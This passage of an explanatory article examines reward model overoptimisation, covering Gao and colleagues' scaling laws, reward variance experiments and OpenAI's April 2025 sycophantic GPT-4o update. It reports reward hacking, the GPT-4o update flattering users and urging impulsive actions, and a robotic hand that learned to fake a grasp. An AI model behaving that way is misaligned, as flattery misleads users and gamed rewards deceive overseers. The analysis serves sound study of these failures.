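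Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores could explain why the true score rose more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, which occur when training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If so, collecting new comparisons as the answers change should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculate that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds β*d* log *k* to the final true score.

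### What later experiments added

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. It measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for answer length did not cure the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

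The 2022 study had no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the most that training can improve the average answer is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, *K* is the limit on the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the request.

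The second limit comes from the number of answers compared. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of *N* answers is on average no more than σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean. Once training has found the best of the answers that people compared, the comparisons can't help it find a better one.

More data therefore bring rapidly diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that engineers should increase *K* roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller *K* leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

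The theory assumes that comparisons carry no information about answers that nobody compared, whereas a real reward model can generalise to new text. Aouad and colleagues nevertheless report that their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experimental results. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons.

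### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. This makes sense for best-of-*n* sampling, because a reward model that orders every pair correctly always picks the best answer available. But reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

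Suppose a language model writes answers A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank A above B, so both are perfectly accurate. But the first step of reinforcement learning makes A more likely in proportion to the difference between the scores, so that step is 40 times smaller with the first reward model.

Multiplying every score by 40 would fix this example, but engineers usually put reward models on a common scale before using them. The difference between decent answers and gibberish can take up most of that scale. If the language model never writes gibberish, the scores of its answers will differ only slightly.

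Razin and colleagues use "reward variance" to mean the spread of a reward model's scores across a language model's likely answers. They prove that the time needed to improve the true reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the limit, however accurate the reward model is.

They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a reward model as the truth. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. These are some of the reward models they compared:

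| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

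Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the training requests, one proxy worked better than the true scores. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and improvement in the true reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and that improvement was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the language model's own answers and −0.51 when it was measured on the dataset's answers.

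The results don't show that accuracy does harm. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including an artificial one the researchers built to be accurate and slow. An average of accuracy and reward variance predicted improvement better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. The proxies' advantage was also temporary. In longer runs, the true reward levels off sooner with a proxy and may fall.

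The table also shows why a benchmark score can mislead. The reward model trained only on the dataset's answers was the most accurate of the three proxies on those answers and the least accurate on what the language model wrote. As with the regret bound for recommenders, a low error on recorded cases guarantees little if the new system chooses different ones.

Razin and colleagues then trained several language models with four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, a common accuracy benchmark. No reward model was best for every language model. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance, and training increased the reward it assigned the most, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the reward model was inaccurate. Developers can therefore use benchmark accuracy to help rule out bad reward models, but not to determine which of the good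 ones will work best with a particular language model.

All these experiments use another reward model as the ground truth, so they measure how well training recovers that model's preferences, not how satisfied people would be.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

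OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

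The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It decided to trust the users' response and release the update.

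The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will produce flattery, and a test that counts the same ratings will show an improvement. Netflix's A/B tests were a better check on its recommenders because the tests measured whether members kept paying, while the models predicted plays.

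By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

A few days later OpenAI announced changes to its launch process. It would test for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B tests looked good. The last commitment addresses the failure most directly, because it lets the judgement of a few careful testers outweigh a favourable score. But OpenAI made these promises within a week of the failure, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

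### Which failures came from the label?

Asking whether more data of the same kind would help separates the cases fairly well:

| Case | Was the label wrong before anyone optimised for it? | Would more of the same data help? | What happened under more pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical risk score | Yes, equally ill patients had different costs | No | Not tested, but the gap existed at every level of the score |
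| Gao and colleagues' experiment | No, the labels matched the gold model exactly | Yes | The true score rose, then fell |
| GPT-4o update | Probably, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers | Probably not | Unknown |

The medical score failed only because of its label. Equally ill Black and White patients would have had different costs even if no hospital had ever used the score. Choosing only the top 3% of patients made the error matter more but didn't cause it.

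In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every label was right by design, so the true score could fall only because training favored answers that the reward model scored wrongly. The experiment is a clear example of strong Goodhart's law.

The perfectly accurate but slow reward model fits neither description. It ranked outputs correctly but gave training too little signal, much like a count of wrong answers that stays flat when the parameters change slightly.

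The problem with the GPT-4o update probably came from both a flawed label and optimisation pressure. People already preferred agreeable answers before OpenAI trained on that preference, and training then made such answers more common. To find out how much each contributed, OpenAI could have adapted the Goodhart test for recommenders. It could have trained several versions on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for different lengths of time, then asked users some weeks later whether the advice had been good.

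The remedies also differ. The hospital needed a new label, while Gao and colleagues' proxies would have worked better with more comparisons or if optimization had stopped earlier. With human raters, developers may need both kinds of remedy. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from people who were fooled in the same way would only have taught it to do this more reliably.
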